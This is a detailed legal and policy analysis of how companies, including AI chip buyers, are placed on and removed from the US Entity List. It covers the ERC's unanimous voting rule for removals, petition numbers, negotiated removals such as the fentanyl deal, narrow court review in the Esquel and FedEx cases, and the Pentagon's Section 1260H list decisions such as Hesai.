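Whether the rule covers a company depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. That may not be obvious for an AI company that Chinese founders started in Shanghai and then moved to Singapore, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. BIS corrected its chip rules in April 2024 but gave no guidance on how to determine where a company is headquartered, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out.

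The data center makes the initial decision. The company can show the data center its share registers, board minutes and evidence of where its executives work. It can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion or persuade the data center to apply for a license, and it can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. It can't use the ERC's removal procedure, which is open to listed companies, the owners and operators of listed addresses and, when the Affiliates Rule is in force, affiliates of listed companies.

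Even a favorable opinion from BIS would not require the data center to take the company back. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A cautious operator may decide that a customer with complicated ties to China isn't worth the risk.

A company's location alone can restrict it. The country rule for advanced chips applies regardless of the buyer's record. BIS can also put an address on the Entity List without naming a company, for example when several listed companies have used it, and the restrictions then apply to every company using that address. The address's owner or operator may ask for removal, but the regulation does not mention tenants, so an innocent tenant may do better to move.

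### Stopping evasion without judging each company

The best argument for these rules is that people can set up companies faster than officials can investigate them. BIS took about two years to list Megaspeed, while a smuggler can register a new firm in days. A new firm also has no record for the ERC to judge. If a listed company owns most of the new firm, it can usually order the firm's managers to hand over the chips, even against their wishes, so an automatic restriction is reasonable.

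The argument is weaker for Gamma, whose two listed shareholders may be rivals with no common plan and no control over the business. The headquarters test is cruder still, because it treats a military supplier and a medical software developer alike until someone applies for a license. It rests on the view that the Chinese government could make either company share what it has built. That may be a sound reason to control the most powerful chips, but it is a judgment about the government and has little to do with the individual company.

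Ownership and headquarters rules are in one respect fairer than a listing, because they depend on facts that a company can often prove with documents, unlike a "significant risk". They also carry no public accusation. But by the time a company proves its case, its supplier may already have decided to stop selling to it. Crosignani and colleagues found that listings already make suppliers warier of unlisted Chinese customers. Strict liability for misjudging a customer's ownership gives suppliers another reason to stop selling.

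It is still unclear how much evasion the rules prevent, because the Affiliates Rule was in force too briefly to give much evidence and the remote access rule is only weeks old. A determined evader can keep its declared stake at 49 percent or hide behind a nominee, and red-flag checks will catch only some of those who do. Meanwhile, an honest company that reports its shareholders accurately loses its supply. The exclusion request matters a great deal to such a company because it is the first point at which officials have to consider the company itself, but the request needs the vote of every department to succeed.

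## How a company gets off the US Entity List

To get off the Entity List, a company must send a written petition to the End-User Review Committee (ERC), the same committee that put it on the list. The committee's member departments vote in private, and one vote against removal is normally enough to keep the company listed.

### What a petition contains and who decides it

Section 744.16 of the export regulations lets any listed company ask the ERC to remove or modify its entry. A modification can be useful even if the company stays listed. For example, a data center operator might accept that it will get no advanced chips but ask BIS to stop requiring a license for office software.

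The company writes in English to the ERC's chair at the Commerce Department and gives its reasons. It doesn't have to fill in a form. It can write at any time and send "as much or as little information as it wishes", according to *Entity List and Unverified List Requests*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prepared around 2017 for a federal review of paperwork. BIS wrote that each decision depends on the company's information, the original reason for the listing and the policies in effect at the time. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025), a law review article, cites a law firm's advice that cooperating with the US government and giving assurances of future compliance help a company's case.

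A company can supply evidence and assurances, but it can't change US policy toward its country. It also has to write the petition without having seen the evidence against it. Being candid in the petition is risky too, because BIS passes it to every department on the ERC and gives no specific promise of confidentiality, although the law limits what BIS may disclose to the public. Commerce, which chairs the ERC, also investigated Megaspeed. A full account of past sales might be Megaspeed's best argument for removal, but it might also help prosecutors.

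The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first reviews the petition internally. The chair of the End-User Review Committee then refers it to the member departments, which vote on it. A senior Commerce official signs the reply, which under BIS rules must state the decision and that it is final, but need not give reasons. A refused company may therefore never learn whether its evidence was weak, whether it answered the wrong suspicion, or whether a single department blocked the removal.

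A company whose removal petition is refused can't use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure. It can try to sue, though US courts review these decisions only narrowly. Section 744.16 sets no waiting period before a new petition, but without reasons for the refusal, the company has little idea what to change. Even a successful petitioner stays under the license requirement until BIS publishes the removal in the Federal Register.

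### Why the 30-day limit does not limit the wait

As with listings, the ERC has 30 days to vote on a petition, counted from the day the chair circulates it. No rule limits how long BIS's internal review can take before then. If BIS studied a petition for five months and the ERC voted 30 days after circulation, the company would wait six months even though the ERC met its deadline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for companies defines the limit slightly differently, as 30 days from when the ERC receives the appeal. According to the guidance, the internal review may add to this. Postponed votes, disputes that go to a higher committee and publication delays can lengthen the wait further, as they can for a listing.

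### How much the unanimity rule matters

If each of four departments considering a petition is independently 80 percent likely to favor removal, the chance that all four favor it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

If three votes were enough, the company would also win whenever exactly one department voted no. Each of the four departments has about a 10 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) of being the lone opponent, which adds another 41 percentage points and brings the total to 82 percent. To have the same chance under the unanimity rule, the company would need each department to be about 95 percent likely to support it. If the Treasury also votes and is 80 percent likely to support the company, the chance of unanimity falls to 33 percent, while the chance of a majority rises to 94 percent.

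The assumption that the departments vote independently is probably a poor one, because they read the same petition and talk to one another. If they always voted alike, the petition would have an 80 percent chance of success under either rule. But the average may also include one department that usually objects. If three departments were each 95 percent likely to agree and the fourth only 20 percent likely, the petition would succeed 17 percent of the time under unanimity and 88 percent of the time with three votes out of four.

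Adding a company to the list takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A company can therefore stay on the list when three of the four departments think it does not belong there, even though they would not list it if they were considering it for the first time.

A department that favors removal can challenge a veto by taking the lost vote to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy or higher, where unanimity is not required. The company needs a department that cares enough about its case to do so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, 45 license applications went that far that year, but the report has no equivalent figure for removal petitions.

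One argument for requiring a unanimous vote to remove a company is that the departments know different things. The Energy Department may recognize a nuclear supplier that looks harmless to the other departments, which could outvote it under majority rule. That is a good reason to let one department block a removal while the others examine its objection, but a weaker reason to let it keep a company listed for years without having to explain the objection to the company.

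### The same committee's rule for trusted buyers

The ERC also runs BIS's validated end-user program for trusted buyers. Suppliers can ship specified goods to these buyers under a general authorization, without a separate license for each sale. At the end of fiscal year 2023, the program had eleven buyers in China and one in India.

The ERC needs a unanimous vote to grant this status but only a majority to withdraw it, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation. The Entity List also lets one department stop the ERC from loosening a restriction and lets a majority tighten it, so its voting rule doesn't single out listed companies for punishment. This is presumably because officials can lift a needless restriction later but can't recall goods they should not have released.

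That reasoning fits trusted buyers better than listed companies. A buyer without trusted status can still obtain goods under ordinary licenses, but a company that stays on the list usually faces a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made licenses for listed companies very rare. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports more than 2,100 under the Biden administration (roughly 130 a quarter), mostly for SMIC and Huawei, and 16 in the last three quarters of 2025 (about five a quarter).

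Candidates for trusted status also get a better procedure. The ERC may ask a candidate for more information, and the 30-day clock stops until the candidate answers. If the government proposes a candidate, it notifies the company before the committee decides. Companies can also get notice before they lose the status. On September 2, 2025, BIS announced that it was ending the status of three chip plants in China, those of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), but the change took effect almost four months later, on December 31 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS described the change as closing a loophole and did not accuse the plants of diversion, which may be why it was willing to wait.

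### How many companies ask and how many succeed

Nobody outside the government can calculate the success rate of removal petitions. BIS stated around 2017 that it publishes neither the petitions nor statistics based on them. In its report for fiscal year 2023, it reported 465 additions to the Entity List but did not give the number of removals alongside that figure.

The best evidence on the number of petitions comes from the estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must make of the paperwork it creates. BIS received about seven petitions in 2010, according to its *Entity List Requests*, and reported an average of about eight a year around 2017. In early 2023 it expected only five a year for the Entity List and the Unverified List combined, according to the Federal Register's *Entity List and Unverified List Requests*. By May 2026 it expected 20 for the two lists, according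 to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

The later figures are forecasts and may be well off the true number, but they are very small compared with the list. The Entity List had more than 2,656 entries at the end of fiscal year 2023, or about 530 for each expected request. Kharon counted more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, or about 170 for each request forecast for 2026.

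The small number does not prove that the procedure is unfair. Many listed parties are front companies or weapons institutes that have no honest case to make. Others may have a good case but doubt that anyone will accept it, or may not want to open their records to the US government. The work involved in a serious petition may also deter some. BIS estimated in 2026 that a request takes 15 hours, which might be enough for a letter about mistaken identity but not for an audit of thousands of AI chips.

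BIS publishes individual removals, which show how long some companies spent on the list. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese information technology company, was on it for more than four years, from July 2020 to October 2024. Moloney found that Vortex Electronics, FIMCO FZE and Hosoda Taiwan each spent three years on the list, and criticizes the ERC for taking far longer than 30 days. However, these periods are counted from the listing, and the published notices do not give the dates of the petitions, so Hefei Bitland may have spent most of its four years preparing its request rather than waiting for an answer.

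The ERC can move much faster. On November 10, 2025, it removed Arrow China Electronics Trading and deleted six aliases from the entry of Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) (Federal Register, 2025). BIS had published the Hong Kong company's entry a month earlier. Arrow China's removal was the only one from November 10 through the end of June 2026, whereas BIS had added 143 companies between March and October 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's count.

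One of the two August 2026 rules that shortened the list removed the Istanbul branch of Atempo, a Turkish company, based on information submitted under the petition procedure. BIS did not disclose the information, according to Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026).

A company should not always have to request its removal, because the ERC must regularly check whether the grounds for each listing still apply and whether the names and addresses are correct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that this happens every year. The review should catch errors like the two names that BIS used for one Chengdu company in January 2025. But BIS publishes no figures on how many entries the review changes, and when it explains a removal, it usually cites a petition. For example, all three removals in a 2017 rule came from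 the companies' own requests, according to BIS's *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017).

The Unverified List is easier to get off and might offer a model for the Entity List. BIS removes a company from the Unverified List once it can confirm that the company is a genuine and reliable buyer. The company knows that it mainly has to cooperate with a check, and Commerce decides alone. In fiscal year 2023, BIS added 63 names to the list and removed 83. A simple check would not always settle the graver suspicions that put companies on the Entity List, but it might settle some, such as whether a data center still has the chips it bought.

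### When the facts were wrong or the company has changed

The End-User Review Committee (ERC) may remove a company because the listing was a mistake, because the company has reformed or because governments have struck a deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely explains which of these happened. In one notice, BIS said it was removing a person because the ERC had decided to approve that person's request. When it explained Hefei Bitland's removal, BIS cited only information it had received and a review it had conducted.

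The Arrow notice is more informative. BIS cited new information about how the six aliases were related to Arrow China, which looks like a factual correction. It also cited the companies' commitments to improve their export compliance, which looks like reform. The Hong Kong company stayed on the list with a presumption of denial for all items, so the ERC was able to treat companies in the same corporate group differently when it had evidence to do so. That should be relevant to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which BIS listed together with the Megaspeed companies.

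A mistake about identity or ownership is probably the easiest ground to prove, since the company can use registers and contracts as evidence. A mistaken inference about future diversion is much harder to correct, because the company has to work out which of its dealings caused the concern before it can give an innocent explanation for them.

The legal test for listing counts past involvement in harmful activities, so a company that once diverted chips could meet it forever, even after it reforms. The ERC does not seem to read the test so strictly. In the Arrow notice, BIS found that the companies did not pose a significant risk of future involvement. But BIS has published no standard for how long a company must behave well, what controls it must install or whether replacing its managers would help.

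A company seeking removal has to pay for reforms without knowing which ones will count. A chip buyer might let outsiders count its hardware every quarter, drop its riskiest customers and hire compliance staff, and still be refused because one of the reviewing departments wanted something else. If that department doesn't say what it wanted, the company can't tell whether another year of good conduct would be worth the expense.

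### The police institute and the fentanyl talks

The clearest example of a negotiated removal is the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security. The United States listed the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. It removed the institute on November 16, 2023, a day after a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi (Caixin, *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist*, 2023).

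The State Department linked the removal to drug policy. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, said the listing "was a barrier to achieving cooperation" on stopping the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. China had complained about the listing for some time. Qin Gang, then its ambassador in Washington, had called it "shocking" that the United States would restrict the institute while asking for help with fentanyl, according to Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023).

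Miller's explanation did not require the institute to have reformed or the original allegations to be false. A Chinese scholar quoted by the Global Times (2023) nevertheless described the removal as the United States rectifying "its past errors". Several Republicans on a House subcommittee objected to removing a listing in exchange for cooperation, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China's help on fentanyl*.

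BIS also worded this notice slightly differently from usual. It attributed the decision to "a removal proposal" (Federal Register, 2023), whereas in the Arrow notice it cited information received under section 744.16, which covers petitions. Any member department may propose a removal, so one of them may well have started this case, but the wording doesn't confirm it.

The law allows such a bargain because foreign policy interests alone can justify a listing. A government could reasonably judge that reducing fentanyl deaths mattered more than keeping one laboratory on the list. The institute is also part of the Chinese state, so the United States was negotiating with the body that controlled it, which would not be true for most private chip buyers.

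### The trade truce since 2025

The truce between the United States and China has so far helped companies that are not on the Entity List more than those on it. Affiliates of listed companies have gained from the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The administration also held back the listing of DeepSeek and other firms, which had been approved for the list in 2025, according to the Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China has in turn suspended measures against 11 companies on its own "unreliable entity list".

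Arrow China's removal is the one most plausibly connected with the truce, because it took effect on the same day as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. But the timing is weak evidence. BIS gave reasons specific to the companies, and Beijing had no obvious reason to demand the removal of a company whose parent is an American electronics distributor.

Suspending a rule or delaying a listing suits negotiators better than removing a company. They can reverse a suspension quickly if talks fail, and the ERC doesn't have to vote on whether a particular company has become safe. But neither measure helps a company already on the list, and a company whose listing was approved but delayed, such as DeepSeek, has no entry to petition against.

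### What bargaining does to the incentive to reform

A company will pay for reform only if it raises the chance of removal enough to justify the cost. Suppose removal would be worth $100 million to a listed chip buyer, reform would cost $35 million, and the company would have no chance of removal without it. If reform made each of four departments 80 percent likely to support the company, independently of the others, the chance of removal under the unanimity rule would be 41 percent. That chance would be worth $41 million, so the company would do better to reform.

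Suppose there is also a 25 percent chance that a deal between governments will remove the company whether it reforms or not. Reform makes a difference only in the other 75 percent of cases, so its value falls to about $31 million, which is less than it costs. The company would do better to lobby its own government and wait. If three votes out of four were enough for removal, reform would still be worth about $61 million even with the chance of a deal, so the voting rule and the prospect of a deal together weaken the incentive to reform. These numbers are invented and again assume independent votes, but any chance of removal without reform weakens that incentive to some degree.

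Bargaining could also hurt a company that has already reformed. If officials think Beijing will later offer concessions in exchange for the company's removal, they have a reason to refuse its petition now. Nobody has shown that the ERC does this, but the ERC need not give reasons for a refusal, so a company could not tell if it did.

Pressure on governments can sometimes make it easier for companies to clear themselves. BIS officials can't carry out end-use checks in China unless the Chinese government schedules them, so an honest Chinese company may be unable to clear itself without its government's cooperation. BIS adopted a policy of moving companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List when their governments failed to schedule checks in time, and credited it with clearing the backlog of checks in China. The policy was hard on companies that hadn't caused the delay. But the checks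 BIS wanted the Chinese government to schedule were directly relevant to whether the companies could be trusted, and a company that passed its check had earned its removal. The police institute had no comparable reason to change its conduct under the fentanyl bargain.

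## What US courts can review in an Entity List decision

A company that cannot persuade the ERC to remove it can sue the Commerce Department in federal court. But Congress has exempted Entity List decisions from the law that normally lets US courts review whether an agency had good reasons and enough evidence. To win, the company has to show that BIS flagrantly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

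### Ordinary review and the exemption from it

Most people who challenge a US agency's decision rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which, as Pagano explains, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. The judge reads the evidence the agency had and asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion from it, and whether the agency explained its reasoning. The judge does not decide from scratch whether the company is dangerous. This kind of review would help a company like PowerAir, the Singapore firm that BIS listed with the Sophgo companies without explaining the connection. A court could order BIS to produce its evidence about PowerAir, and could cancel the listing if there was none.

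Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts what officials do under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers section 551, which defines terms; sections 553 through 559, which deal mainly with rulemaking and hearings; and sections 701 through 706, which give people the right to sue and set the tests that courts apply. One of the exemption's two exceptions concerns civil penalties, so a supplier that BIS wants to fine for selling to a listed company is entitled to a formal hearing, but the listed company is not.

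The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption. While that act was in force, an appendix to a National Academies report argued that courts could review more export decisions without endangering national security if they kept to nonpolitical questions. One such question would be whether BIS has confused two firms. Congress nevertheless put the exemption into ECRA in 2018.

A listed company can still bring an ultra vires claim, meaning a claim that an agency acted wholly outside the power the law gave it. Courts heard such claims long before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. In the leading modern case, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the federal labor board had put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers without holding the vote that the statute required.

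The company can also bring a constitutional claim, but foreign parties without a sufficient connection to the United States cannot invoke the right to due process, according to Allen's *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The Pentagon list cases, such as that of the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, are more useful for determining how much notice the Constitution requires.

### The Esquel case

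Changji Esquel Textile operated a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. The US government has determined that the authorities there imprison Uyghurs and subject them to forced labor. In July 2020, BIS added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, saying that Changji used forced labor by members of Muslim minority groups.

Changji denied this and petitioned for removal. While still on the list, it sued together with its parent company, saying it had received no notice and no chance to rebut the finding. The companies alleged violations of ECRA, BIS regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Due Process Clause. They also requested a preliminary injunction to suspend the listing during the case, but based that request only on the claim that the listing was ultra vires (beyond the agency's legal authority). The trial court denied the injunction in 2021.

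The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal on July 19, 2022. Judge Katsas, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), set out three things that a company must show to win an ultra vires claim:

- Congress has not expressly barred judicial review;
- there is no other procedure for reviewing the claim;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

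The outcome depended on the third requirement. Changji mainly argued that BIS had listed it for a purpose the statute did not allow. ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy, with reference to a passage about weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a different passage.

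This was a respectable reading of the statute, but the court did not have to decide whether it was the best one. Katsas relied on a catch-all provision that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the act's stated purposes, and no provision prohibits listing companies for that purpose. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that the Secretary could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. They invoked several standard rules of interpretation, such as the rule that naming some things implies excluding others. The court answered that these rules can settle close questions but could not produce a clear prohibition here.

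This kind of argument would be even weaker for an AI chip company, because the passage that ECRA names includes "military programs." The company might do better if BIS ignored the plain words of the statute, for example by listing an American company as a foreign person, but few mistakes are that obvious.

Changji's other argument, which is more relevant to chip companies, was that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that the regulation requires for a listing. The court doubted that an ultra vires claim could rest on a regulation, because such claims enforce limits set by Congress, and BIS wrote this limit itself. Even if it could, Katsas wrote, the court would have "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". Doing so would largely recreate the review that Congress had forbidden.

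Under this ruling, the courts will not check whether the ERC had specific facts. If BIS listed Apex because it misread a contract, a court would treat that as a mistake about the facts and leave the listing in place. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide the due process claim. But most of its objections to the ultra vires claim were legal, and better evidence at trial would not have overcome those.

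### FedEx and the nuclear waste case

Eleven days before the Esquel decision, the same court rejected FedEx's challenge to Commerce's view that a carrier can be liable for aiding an illegal export without knowing that the export is illegal. Commerce had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to two listed organizations, one in France and one in Pakistan. FedEx settled for $500,000 and then sued.

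FedEx argued that Congress had barred only review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so courts should apply a similar standard to ultra vires claims, which allege that an agency exceeded its legal authority. Judge Millett, in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), replied that this would restore the review Congress had prohibited. The court held, quoting an earlier case, that "garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough." It added that judges owe the government special deference on foreign policy and national security, which makes these claims even harder to win.

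The Supreme Court endorsed the narrow approach in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local landowner had challenged a license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Normally, only parties to the licensing proceeding could seek court review, and neither challenger was a party. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let them sue anyway on an ultra vires theory and canceled the license.

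The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. The majority held that the challengers had presented an ordinary argument about the agency's authority as an ultra vires claim, and that they could have obtained judicial review another way. The three dissenters did not adopt the ultra vires theory either. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that such a claim is "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He was quoting his own 2009 opinion as a D.C. Circuit judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*.

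Farah reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (2025) that at least two legal experts thought the decision might limit ultra vires claims. The decision changes little for a listed company that sues in Washington, D.C., where the courts already applied a strict test, but it makes a more lenient court elsewhere much harder to find.

The government may also cite the opinion's statement that ultra vires claims are unavailable where a statutory review scheme "forecloses all other forms of judicial review". That argument would be weak for ECRA, which names only sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, and in the FedEx appeal the government did not dispute that some review remained. The government also cannot point to another route to judicial review, because a removal petition goes to the ERC and never reaches a judge.

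### Whether Loper Bright helps

A more promising argument for listed companies relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. A company might now argue that BIS has read "national security" too broadly.

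Moloney tests this argument using the method of *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its power to block foreign "property". The court looked at dictionaries from the time of the statute, earlier court decisions, the agency's own definition and the surrounding words. Moloney applies the same steps to ECRA and finds that the act mentions national security nineteen times, in connection with matters ranging from weapons to technological leadership. Moloney predicts that a court would probably uphold BIS's broad reading, but sees a risk of closer scrutiny and advises BIS to reduce that risk by giving listed companies more facts.

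The prediction is probably right, but the argument faces a more basic obstacle. *Loper Bright* relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and ECRA exempts listings from that section. Moloney, who wrote the article as a law student, cites the exemption only in connection with public comments. The article's version of the Esquel test also omits the requirement of a clear prohibition. Nor does the article analyze "foreign policy", a separate ground for listing that would allow many listings even if a court read "national security" narrowly.

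In both the FedEx and Esquel cases, the D.C. Circuit said that ultra vires review was harder on challengers than the Chevron doctrine. The end of that doctrine has therefore made ordinary lawsuits against agencies easier to win, but it has not made it easier for a listed company to overturn its listing.

A company could still cite *Loper Bright* against the extra deference that courts give on security matters. The Court relied partly on *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established judges' duty to say what the law is, and ECRA did not repeal that duty. But to rule for the company, even a judge who gave BIS no deference would have to find a clear prohibition in the statute. *Loper Bright* is also about interpreting statutes, so it offers little to a company whose complaint is that it never diverted any chips.

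### Why companies on the Treasury's list get more review

Placement on the Treasury's SDN List freezes a party's property and cuts off its trade, yet courts review whether the Treasury has supported these listings with reasons and evidence. The statute behind most of them has no exemption like ECRA's. Allen describes three arguments a listed party can make under section 706: that the Treasury's decision was arbitrary, that it skipped a legally required procedure, or that it unreasonably delayed its answer to a removal petition. The delay claim would be especially useful to companies on the Entity List, whose petitions can go unanswered indefinitely.

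Judges still defer heavily to the Treasury. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit called its review in one such case "extremely deferential". Allen finds that courts have been willing to consider whether foreign parties without constitutional rights should get similar procedural protection under the Administrative Procedure Act, but have yet to grant it. Even so, Treasury officials know that a judge may read the file, which gives them a reason to make sure it contains evidence about the right company.

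One defense of the difference is that freezing property takes away something a company already owns, while an Entity listing restricts what others may sell to it. That distinction matters less for a data center operator that has few assets in the United States but can't run its business without American chips. The need for secrecy doesn't explain the difference well either, because the Treasury also relies on classified evidence when it lists suspected terrorists and weapons suppliers.

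### Asking for the listing file

ECRA does not exempt BIS from section 552, the Freedom of Information Act. That act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses to release them, so a listed company can at least try to obtain the proposal the ERC voted on.

The law firm Husch Blackwell did this for Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese chipmaker that BIS listed in December 2022 together with its Japanese subsidiary. The firm asked for the final proposals on September 27, 2023, and sued almost exactly a year later, according to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024). BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025).

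In October 2025, Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington held that BIS had not justified withholding the rest. BIS had said that the information was top secret and that releasing it would cause "grave damage" to national security, but it had not explained how.

BIS had also relied on a confidentiality clause in ECRA, which it read as covering information connected with the ERC's work on changes to the list. Bates found this "too expansive a view". The clause gives examples of protected information, and he ruled that other information qualifies only if someone submitted or obtained it in connection with a similar activity. He noted ECRA's policy of transparency. He also noted that Commerce had asked Congress to protect "all information" submitted under an earlier export law, but Congress had protected only "export data".

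Bates denied both sides' requests for judgment and did not order BIS to release the pages. He also declined, at that stage, to read the documents in private, so BIS could still justify withholding them with a better explanation. The ruling came more than two years after the request for the documents and almost three years after the listing. Even if the full file contained no real evidence, the Esquel decision would prevent a court from canceling the listing for that reason. The file would be more useful in a petition to the ERC, because the company would know which allegations to answer.

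## What the Pentagon list cases decided about notice, reasons and evidence

Companies on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list can ask a court for ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress gave that list no exemption like the one in ECRA. Over twelve days in August 2026, federal judges in Washington ruled on challenges by three listed companies: the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec, the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai. All three succeeded at least in part, but only WuXi AppTec has come off the list.

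### What the Pentagon has to find and publish

The list covers companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. The Pentagon may list such a company if it is owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or certain other state bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry. In December 2024, Congress added the word "affiliated" and defined it loosely as "in close formal or informal association". It also began requiring the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists, but not to warn the company in advance.

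The justifications are short. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which contains the June list, the Pentagon wrote that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. It added that Alibaba contributes to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the industry ministry. The memory-chip maker CXMT got one sentence about its ties to the same two bodies. Both companies know which state bodies the Pentagon has in mind. But a large Chinese company probably deals with the industry ministry in many ways, and the notice doesn't specify which dealings counted against either company.

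### Why Hesai had a right to due process

Hesai makes lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light and helps cars drive themselves. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai on additional grounds, again without showing it the evidence or inviting a reply. The trial court upheld the new listing, but the D.C. Circuit reversed on August 18, 2026.

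In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia first considered whether the listing had taken anything from Hesai that the Constitution protects. Under the stigma-plus test, a company must show, in addition to damage to its reputation, either that the government deprived it of a legal right or that the stigma is so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its trade.

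The idea that a lost legal right can supply the "plus" comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores that banned sales of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court explained that the ban had been critical to that result because it took away her right to buy liquor "in common with the rest of the citizenry", as well as shaming her.

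Hesai had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts and to receive some forms of federal aid. The Pentagon did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation, but argued that the company had not named any contract or grant it wanted. The court replied that losing eligibility is itself the injury, and that nobody in *Constantineau* had asked whether the woman planned to buy alcohol. The court left open whether the same would hold for a company with no interest in government work.

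### What the Pentagon had to give Hesai

To decide what procedure Hesai should have had, the court turned to two cases about the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. Under *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), officials who have tentatively decided to list an organization must notify it, disclose the unclassified material they intend to rely on and let it respond, at least in writing. They must do this before the listing unless they show a "particularized need" to postpone these steps.

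The later case, *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), or *PMOI*, concerned a group that had asked the State Department to take it off the list. The group could submit evidence, but it saw the unclassified record only after the decision was final. The court held that this was inadequate because the group could not rebut the material officials were collecting against it.

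A company petitioning the ERC for removal from the Entity List is in much the same position, since it doesn't see the file either.

The D.C. Circuit had already applied the terrorism cases to a business in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned a presidential order blocking a corporation from acquiring four companies. In *Hesai*, the court saw no reason to treat the Section 1260H list differently.

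These requirements are modest. The Pentagon does not have to hold an oral hearing, disclose classified evidence or let an outsider make the decision. It can still list a company after reading the company's reply.

### Evasion and harmless error

The Pentagon defended its silence partly by arguing that the list protects national security. The court had rejected the same general argument in *NCRI*. Security concerns can justify withholding classified documents, but they do not by themselves justify waiting to hear from a company until after listing it.

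The Pentagon also argued that a company warned of a listing might hide its owners, move assets into new firms or conceal information about its activities. The court did not dismiss this possibility, and it discussed a Supreme Court case in which officials had seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. But Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list for months when the Pentagon relisted it. The Pentagon could not explain what Hesai would have hidden in October that it had no reason to hide before.

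Finally, the Pentagon argued that the missing procedure had done no harm, since Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. This argument has some force, because Hesai had seen the unclassified record by the time it argued the appeal and could have said how it would have responded. The court still followed its terrorism cases, in which it had refused to guess what officials would have done with a reply they never received. It noted that the October listing rested on new grounds, so knowing about the first listing had not prepared Hesai to contest the second.

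Requiring proof of harm would also give officials little reason to follow the rule. They could skip the notice each time and later argue to a deferential judge that the company would have lost anyway.

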